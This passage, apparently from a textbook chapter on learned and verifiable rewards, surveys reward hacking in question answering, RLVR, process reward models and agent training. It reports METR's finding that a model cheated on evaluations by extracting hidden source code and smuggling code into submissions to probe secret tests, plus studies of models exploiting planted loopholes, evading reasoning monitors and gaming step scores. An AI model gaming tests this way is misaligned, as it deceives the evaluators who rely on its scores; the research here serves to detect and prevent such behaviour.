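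Researchers can therefore look for the problem before training by checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. To repair this case, Luo and colleagues redrew each simulated video with the other drawers back in their original positions and had Robometer score it again, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on those scores raised success to 31% in simulation and left wrong-drawer failures at 16%, about the same as training on true completion.

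Continual correction would also help here, but only with a reliable record of which attempts succeeded. Robometer includes a success test that researchers can use to end an episode. In a related experiment with the drawers, that test accepted 73% of real successes and 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer. If success visitation matching used this test to label attempts, it would add most wrong-drawer attempts to the positive examples, and each update would train the classifier to reward them.

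## Right answers from wrong programs in question answering

Unlike Robometer's success test, a check on answers to questions can be accurate every time. It can still reward the wrong behaviour, because a system can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Agarwal, Liang and colleagues at Google studied a system that answers questions about tables by writing short programs (*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, 2019). The system receives a reward of 1 if its program's output matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and its training data includes no correct programs.

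This reward is sparse because few of the possible programs output the right answer. It is also *underspecified*, meaning it doesn't distinguish deliberate successes from accidental ones.

### Three programs with the same answer

One of the researchers' examples asks which nation won the most silver medals. These are the first three rows of the table:

| Rank | Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
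| 1 | USA | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | GBR | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | CHN | 8 | 11 |

The correct program finds the row with the most silver medals and outputs "USA". A program that finds the most gold medals and one that takes the top-ranked nation both give the same answer, so all three earn a reward of 1. Another table might list Norway first, with 6 gold and 3 silver, and Kenya second, with 5 gold and 7 silver. On that table, the correct program outputs "Kenya", while the other two output "Norway".

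This is an outcome error, because the designers want a program that does what the question asks but record only whether its output is right.

When a program answers a question about a table, the right answer is only evidence that the program was right. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules fully define a win. A checkmate counts even if the winner stumbled into it, and a program that wins every game has done all its designers asked. Designers of Go programs can choose between the win and the score, but the rules define both exactly.

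Agarwal and colleagues found that MAPO, the earlier method they built on, produced some programs that reached the right answer by accident. For a question about the densest tree in India, one program selected the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India. For a question about how many languages have at least 20,000 speakers, another program counted those with more than 20,000, which gives the same answer unless a language has exactly 20,000.

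### How Meta Reward Learning adjusts the reward

Meta Reward Learning, or MeRL, gives each program the reward

(φ₁f₁ + φ₂f₂ + …) × R

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each f is a feature of the program and the question, and each φ (phi) is a learned weight. A program with a wrong answer still gets nothing, so the weights only affect how programs with right answers compare. People chose the 11 features, much as they chose the events for the Quake agents. Some features measure how well the program's columns match words in the question, and another counts the program's expressions.

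Suppose the column-matching feature has a weight of 0.8, and a feature on which all three medal programs score 1 has a weight of 0.2. The silver program then earns 1.0 on the first table and the other two earn 0.2.

MeRL learns the policy's weights θ and the reward's weights φ together, using two nested updates:

θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the learned reward on training questions)

φ′ = φ + β × (effect of θ′ on held-out success) × (effect of φ on θ′)

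The first is an ordinary policy update with a bonus for keeping the policy varied. The second uses the chain rule, as Zheng and colleagues did for Atari games, but measures success on questions that the policy update didn't use.

For example, suppose the policy has a single weight θ. It ranks nations by the column named in the question with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and by gold otherwise. If θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. Both choices earn a reward of 1 on the first table, so the first update leaves θ at 0.

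The second update calculates how a larger reward for the named column would affect success on the held-out table. With α = 1, each extra unit of reward would add p(1 − p) = 0.25 to θ. Only the named column leads to "Kenya" on the held-out table, so the chance of success is p, which increases at a rate of 0.25 per unit of θ. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. With β = 1, the reward for the named column therefore rises from 1 to 1.0625, and the next policy update will favour that column.

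Agarwal and colleagues also tested BoRL, which doesn't need these gradients. It picks a complete set of reward weights, trains a policy with them and uses the policy's held-out accuracy to choose the next set. This is closer to how the Quake agents' rewards evolved. BoRL took 512 trials on one of the two benchmarks.

### Finding enough programs to compare

Neither method can favour the correct program if the search has never found it. The researchers therefore began by training the policy to maximise the average log-probability of all successful programs found so far, which encourages variety. Suppose the search has found the three medal programs. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 averages −3.08, while one that gives each a third averages −1.10, so training moves towards the even spread. Expected reward is the same for both policies, since both always get the right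 answer.

This first stage collects programs that reach the right answer by accident along with correct ones. MAPO then trains on this larger collection. The researchers call the combination of the two stages MAPOX, and MeRL adds the learned reward to it.

### The benchmark results

Agarwal and colleagues used two collections of questions about Wikipedia tables, WikiTableQuestions and the larger WikiSQL. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

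| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX (wider search) | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| BoRL | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

MeRL beat MAPO by 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 on WikiSQL, and its scores were the best at the time for systems trained without example programs. But on WikiSQL, the wider search accounts for 1.8 of the 2.4 points and the learned reward for the other 0.6. On WikiTableQuestions, the learned reward added 0.8 points. These scores count right answers and don't measure how many came from wrong programs.

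A maze experiment gives more direct evidence because the researchers knew which successes were accidental. A blind agent had to follow written directions to a goal. Its training data contained the correct path for each maze and, in most versions of the experiment, also paths that reached the goal without following the directions. In every version, the agent succeeded on nearly all of its training mazes.

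| Training signal | Held-out mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Success with BoRL | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| Success with MeRL | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Correct paths only | 95.7% | 92.6% |

MeRL closed about a fifth of the gap on new mazes. Its gain was twice as large on the held-out mazes, which it had used to adjust the reward, so part of what it learned was probably specific to those mazes.

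### What a held-out check can detect

Held-out questions expose a shortcut only when it gives wrong answers on them. The gold-medal program fails on the Kenya table, so MeRL can lower its reward. For a question about the first "oldest living president", MAPO's program took the first row, which worked because the table was sorted by date. If every held-out table were sorted the same way, this shortcut would always work and the check couldn't detect the mistake.

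The held-out check also counts accidental successes. Agarwal and colleagues argue that MeRL is less sensitive to them because it never trains the policy directly on held-out questions. An accidental success on a held-out question can affect the reward only if a policy trained on other questions tends to repeat it. This protects against coincidences in single tables, but not against a pattern that appears throughout the collection.

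### Language models trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on similar feedback. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and software compares the answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each problem and scores each one as

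(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If two of four responses are right, those two score +1 and the other two score −1. Every word in a response gets that response's score, so a right answer gets the same credit whether the reasoning was sound or faulty. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are one attempt to fix this.

The software can also misjudge the answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. In another, the checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended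 at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. The second error did more harm because the model could learn to trigger it, which isn't possible when errors occur at random.

One case in the review closely resembles the medal table. A logic benchmark asked for a general rule, but its checker tested only the labels the rule produced. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

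### Measuring how early a solution earns its reward

A model's written reasoning can also look sound when the answer came from somewhere else. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test called TRACE, based on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task. They cut off a model's reasoning at several points, force it to answer and record the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve. In this made-up example, one model solves the problem and another copies a leaked answer:

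| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Copies the answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of about 0.28 and 0.98. Wang and colleagues flag a response if it scores above the model's average from before reinforcement learning.

In one study, researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks and trained Qwen2.5 models on them. In mathematics, they either disguised the right answer as a problem number or let the checker accept any negative number. In coding, they either put a solution in the prompt or accepted any program containing the word "else". To find which responses had used a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

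The researchers compared TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning and look for signs of cheating. They measured both by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were cheating with the share of cheating that was flagged. TRACE beat the strongest monitor by more than 65% in mathematics and a smaller monitor by more than 30% in coding. In a test on a single model with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

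TRACE also helped the researchers find a loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and the model identified the problem numbers. Grouping the responses by the monitor's judgements didn't reveal them.

These were simple loopholes that the researchers had planted, so the results may not carry over to subtler ones. TRACE also depends on the shortcut being easier than the task, so it would probably miss the gold-medal program, which takes as much work as the correct one. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hide the shortcut until the end of their reasoning, but they didn't test this.

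### Improvement from random rewards

A model that improves after training on correct answers has not necessarily learned anything from the rewards, because random rewards can also improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

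Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, but a probability of 0.05 can rise by only 0.01. Clipping could therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit, reasoning by writing code without running it, rose from 65% of responses to more than 90%.

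A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's web training data probably included widely used benchmarks. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

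Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed both explanations. They calculated that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning, and they found that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. They suggest that random rewards harm a strong model less because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether this was enough. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, saved at different points in its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the responses came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The quality of the responses can't explain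 why the later version gained more, since both versions trained on the same ones. Memorisation can't fully explain the gains either, because the researchers had generated the test problems themselves.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. The 4.5-point average comes from 16 runs whose gains total about 72 points, and one run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0% accounts for 66.5 of them. Random rewards therefore did little for most of the runs, and a researcher would need an answer key to identify the good one.

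Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question. They recommend that researchers compare any new reward with a random one, use several model families and test on problems newer than the model. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) ran a similar control for a reward based on a second language model's predictions. When the second model had random weights, the trained model won 55.8% of comparisons with its untrained version. With real second models, it won between 59.2% and 70.0%, so only the gain beyond 55.8% is good evidence that their predictions helped.

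### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Unintended solutions can also distort measurements of a finished model. The independent evaluator METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.

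METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
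| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This may underestimate Sol if it could have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, while counting cheating as success credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, though other evidence led it to believe Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

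AlphaZero could choose only legal moves, so it couldn't win by altering the board. A coding model can alter the environment that tests it, so evaluators must decide which successes count and detect those that don't. METR was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

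## Step-by-step rewards for language models learned from final answers

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution separately instead of giving every step the same credit. Early process reward models learned from solutions in which people had marked every step as positive, neutral or negative (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Marking the steps of difficult mathematics takes skilled people a long time, so researchers looked for ways to get step scores from final answers alone.

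### Finishing a solution many times

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) score a step in a solution by how often it leads to the right answer. They cut the solution off after the step, have a language model finish it eight times, and compare the eight answers with the known one. If six are right, the step gets what they call a soft label of 6/8 = 0.75. Their hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 if none is, so the same step would get 1.

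A process reward model then learns to predict the labels from the text, so it can score a new step without generating continuations. Math-Shepherd trained its model on hard labels because they fitted standard language-model training more easily. Using soft labels instead did not substantially change how well the model ranked solutions.

The soft label estimates a value function by averaging the results of repeated attempts to finish a partial solution. A computer can restore the partial solution exactly before each attempt, which nobody can do with a robot's surroundings.

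Wang, Li and colleagues trained two small language models using the scores as learned rewards, given at the end of each step. For comparison, they trained the same models with an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Training reward | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
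|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| Outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

The step scores did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the outcome reward model was a neural network that estimated whether a solution was right, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores are better than checking each answer against the key.

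Step scores can also show where a mistake occurs. In an exam question about a sequence that starts at 18, a faulty solution gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The outcome reward model scored this solution 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave one with the right answer. Math-Shepherd scored the first step of the faulty solution 0.99, the step with the mistake 0.53 and a later step 0.38.

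### Why a promising step may be wrong

A step's score estimates how likely the model finishing the solution is to reach the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the step is correct. Suppose an unfinished solution contains the line 7 × 8 = 54. A strong model may correct the error in six of eight continuations, so the wrong step scores 0.75. Another solution might contain a correct but unusual substitution that a weak model can't continue from. If all eight continuations fail, the correct step scores 0. A continuation can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which raises the score.

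A hard label marks a wrong step as correct if even one continuation from it reaches the right answer. If each continuation has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of this error is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% with four continuations and 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% with eight. More continuations therefore make the hard label less reliable for this step, while the soft label approaches 0.1.

Wang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they marked 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations. With more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels moved closer to the human marks. Larger models produced better labels. A model trained without the tested questions produced much worse ones, so some of the labels' quality came from the model having seen the questions.

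Because a value depends on the policy, the scores can also go out of date as the policy improves. Before reinforcement learning, using Math-Shepherd scores to choose among 256 Mistral-7B solutions per problem gave the right answer to 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning, choosing by score got 41.1% right and a majority vote got 42.3%. The researchers think the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

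### Step scores from a ratio of probabilities

Finishing a solution many times from each step takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much compute as training an outcome reward model. Their *implicit* process reward needs neither continuations nor step labels.

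The method uses two language models, usually two copies of the same one. The reference model stays fixed, while the other trains on complete solutions marked right or wrong. The score of a solution y is

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the text, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and β is a constant. Training raises r for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones.

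A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

r(y) = β log(ratio for token 1) + β log(ratio for token 2) + …

Each token therefore has its own share of the score, and a step's reward is the sum of the shares of its tokens. In this made-up example, β is 1:

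| Step | Reference model's probability | Trained model's probability | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | +0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole solution | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

Training on final answers has made the model much less likely to write step 2, so that step gets most of the blame.

The running total of these rewards is also a forecast. Yuan and colleagues prove that after t tokens the total is

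q_t = β × log(average of e^(r(y)/β))

where the average covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. To see why, note that e^(r(y)/β) is simply the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). This equals the ratio for the part already written times the ratio for the continuation. Suppose there are two possible continuations. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Their ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1. The average is always 1, because weighting each ratio by the reference model's probability leaves the trained model's probabilities, and those sum to 1. Only the ratio for the part already written remains, and β times its logarithm is q_t.

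Each token's reward is thus the change in a forecast, much like each step's reward in RUDDER's return decomposition. But q_t forecasts the trained score r rather than the true result, so any error in r carries over into the step rewards. The forecast also assumes that the reference model finishes the solution, and the policy being trained may behave differently.

The average in the formula gives more weight to higher-scoring continuations. If two equally likely continuations score 1 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels tend to be too low, because the model often fails on difficult problems, and that hard labels tend to be too high. Their forecast lies between the two, so they expect it to be more accurate. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because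 one of the labels could still be closer to the truth than the forecast.

The scores are also relative to what the reference model would write. The ratios average 1, so they can't all be above 1. Therefore, even on a problem the reference model always solves, at least one correct solution must score zero or less.

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each. The models were better at choosing among 64 solutions to each test problem than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd and six publicly available reward models, some of which score only whole solutions. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data did not improve the results further.

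*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) later found almost no difference between Math-Shepherd and two implicit models. It used several reward models to choose among eight solutions from a stronger language model. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the chosen solution was right 60.4% of the time with Math-Shepherd, and 60.1% and 60.0% with the two implicit models. Choosing a correct solution whenever one of the eight was correct would have scored 69.1%.

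PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses the implicit reward to train a policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it keeps deriving step rewards from the results of new solutions during training and combines them with the outcome reward. It compares each solution's reward with the average for the other solutions to the same problem. If four solutions have outcomes of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the outcome part of this comparison for the first solution is 1 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67.

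PRIME's updates can lower the score of a trick that stops working, which a frozen reward model can't do. But the updates need a reliable check of every answer, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks with two possible outcomes.

### DeepSeek-R1 leaves process rewards out

In 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose researchers had worked on Math-Shepherd, introduced its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its report on the model, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation*.

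One reason was that process reward models had limitations in general reasoning tasks, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists*. A mathematical solution divides fairly naturally into lines that someone can check, but the steps of a plan or an essay are harder to define and judge. The other reason was reward hacking, in which a policy learns to get high scores from a neural network without doing the task better. A program that compares an answer with a key is much harder to exploit.

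Cheng and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a serious problem but blame much of it on how training adds up the scores. In response to DeepSeek, they changed how the scores are combined.

### Adding scores or taking the lowest

Suppose one solution has three correct steps that score 0.9 each, and another has nine filler steps that score 0.8 each and one wrong step that scores 0.1.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
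|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Nine padded steps and an error | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the sum, so it favours the padded solution. More accurate scores wouldn't fix this, because maximising the sum changes which solution is optimal. Even if the reward model scored the error at exactly 0, the padded solution would still get 7.2. A game-playing program rewarded on every move with the estimated value of its position has the same incentive to wait when it is winning.

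When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest score, as Math-Shepherd does. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training and call their method PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. They approximate this by replacing each score r with

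r × e^(−r/T) / (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

where T is a small constant. With T = 0.1, the new scores of the three sound steps add up to 0.9 and those of the padded solution to about 0.11. Nothing else in the training code has to change.

In one example from training, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking, then six steps of a flawed solution. Training on the sum of the step rewards made the thinking steps more likely and the faulty steps less likely, so the model could score highly by thinking without ever solving the problem. Training on the minimum step reward made every step less likely, and the probability of the first mistake fell the most.

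Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models using a process reward model that had learned from PRM800K, a collection of solutions whose steps people had graded. Training on the sum of the step rewards collapsed almost at once. When the minimum step reward was used instead, the models performed about as well as models trained on checked answers and needed 30% as many training steps. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was also trained with checked answers on 10% of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

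The minimum doesn't stop every kind of exploitation. Adding a step can lower the lowest score but never raise it, so a policy may do best by writing very little. Cheng and colleagues saw policies reduce their solutions to a single step or none at all, and they changed other parts of the training calculation to discourage this. Some long, highly repetitive solutions still passed the answer check, and learning from them could ruin a policy within five updates.

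These experiments only partly answer DeepSeek's objection. They show that a process reward model can train a policy in mathematics if the scores are combined carefully. But PURE's reward model depended on marks given by people, and PURE still used some final answers to get its best result. The experiments also don't test the general reasoning tasks that DeepSeek was concerned about.

### Step scores from a language model's own probabilities

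Gadetsky and colleagues used neither human marks nor an answer key in work published in May 2026. Their signal comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model. They show it a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step and record the probability it assigns to each sign. To score a first mistake at step j, they add the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j.

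Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to a plus after each of three steps. The possible verdicts score:

| Verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake at step 1 | log 0.1 | −2.30 |
| First mistake at step 2 | log 0.9 + log 0.7 | −0.46 |
| First mistake at step 3 | log 0.9 + log 0.3 + log 0.4 | −2.23 |
| No mistake | log 0.9 + log 0.3 + log 0.6 | −1.82 |

The most plausible verdict is that the first mistake is at step 2. A separate process reward model then learns to give the highest-scoring verdicts. During this training, the language model judges about 13 solutions together, so that its verdicts on some can inform its verdicts on others.

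Judging solutions together could produce consistent but useless verdicts, a problem Samuel had encountered in his work on checkers. The joint score was sometimes highest when every solution got the same verdict, such as that its first step was wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts are of this kind.

The trained model was much better at finding mistakes than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judging each solution separately. ProcessBench is a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, and its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The trained model scored 58.3 on school problems, compared with 49.8 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 39.8 on the hardest set, compared with 26.6. On the hardest set, it found the first mistake in only 34% of the faulty solutions and recognised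 48% of the sound ones.

Its scores nevertheless worked well as rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies with PURE's minimum rule to compare three rewards: a check of the final answer, the supervised model's scores, and the unsupervised model's scores. The supervised model was trained on solutions with human marks from PRM800K, and the unsupervised model was trained on the same solutions without the marks. The table shows each policy's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

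| Policy | Answer check | Supervised step scores | Unsupervised step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |

The asterisks mark policies that later began to exploit the reward, so the researchers tested the last version of each saved before that happened. The two results therefore look better than they would have at the end of training.

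The unsupervised scores delayed exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Qwen2.5-7B was writing empty or meaningless answers by about the 30th update with the supervised scores, but didn't start exploiting the unsupervised scores until about the 100th. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it then correctly wrote that the equation has two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. Because that single step is correct, the solution's lowest step score is high, even though it never gives a value for n. Neither Qwen2.5-Math policy showed signs of exploiting the unsupervised scores before training ended.

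Surprisingly, a weaker detector of mistakes was a safer reward, and Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why. The comparison also used only Qwen2.5 policies, and random rewards can considerably improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The main results don't include a random reward, so they can't show how much of the improvement over the starting policies came from the step scores. But the step scores did match or slightly beat the answer check under the same conditions.

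### Asking a decision model about each step

In November 2026, *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues) proposed scoring steps with a model not trained to score them for the task. The model was Jev 1.13, a commercial decision model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. The method, DM-PRM, gives it a record of a whole episode and asks whether each step made progress towards completing the task.

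The method turns each probability p into a credit:

credit = (p − average p for the task) / standard deviation

Training then adds the credit to the ordinary GRPO score for that step. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts at a task if they all fail. At the start of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The credits still differed from step to step in those groups.

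Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and two of its extensions, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which also compare steps taken from the same state. The table shows success rates at the end of training.

| Method | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | With DM-PRM | WebShop | With DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.7% | 92.9% | 59.1% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.6% | 93.5% | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.3% | 93.6% | 73.8% | 75.9% |

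The gains over GRPO are large. The smaller WebShop gains over the other two methods are less certain because results varied by several points between runs. Also, 91% of WebShop's test goals appeared in a typical training group. On goals kept out of training, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success from 69.2% to 77.0%, but each was run only once.

To test whether any step score would help, the researchers replaced the decision model with a rule that gave a score of 1 to every valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. After 60 updates on ALFWorld, GRPO succeeded in 32.0% of validation episodes, DM-PRM in 71.1% and the rule in 11.7%. The policy trained with the rule had learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

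Training on the decision model's scores could also discourage necessary actions. An untrained policy on WebShop often buys the wrong product, so at first its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46, while the average for all steps was 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a typical purchase gets a credit of −0.6 and a typical search +1.3. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three updates, although the task requires one.

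Each score was reasonable, since most of those purchases were mistakes, but using the scores as rewards favoured a policy that kept searching. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They acknowledge that their credit isn't potential-based shaping and can change which policy training produces.

DM-PRM uses outcomes but doesn't learn its scores from them. The record given to the decision model includes whether the episode succeeded, and GRPO still rewards the result. The rest of the signal comes from the wording of the question and from whatever Jev 1.13 learned in its own training, which its maker hasn't disclosed to the researchers. In the ALFWorld question, opening an unsearched place or picking up a needed object counts as progress, so a designer still describes the useful subgoals, but in a paragraph of English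 instead of a table of points.

A decision model can also judge mathematics. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used one to judge whether each step in ProcessBench was correct, and it beat a dedicated process reward model by 7.7 points on olympiad problems and 9.2 on the hardest set. Adjusting its probabilities with 100 labelled examples reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.073 to 0.011. These figures measure how well the model judges existing solutions, but a policy in training will also write new kinds of solution, including some that the model wrongly scores highly.
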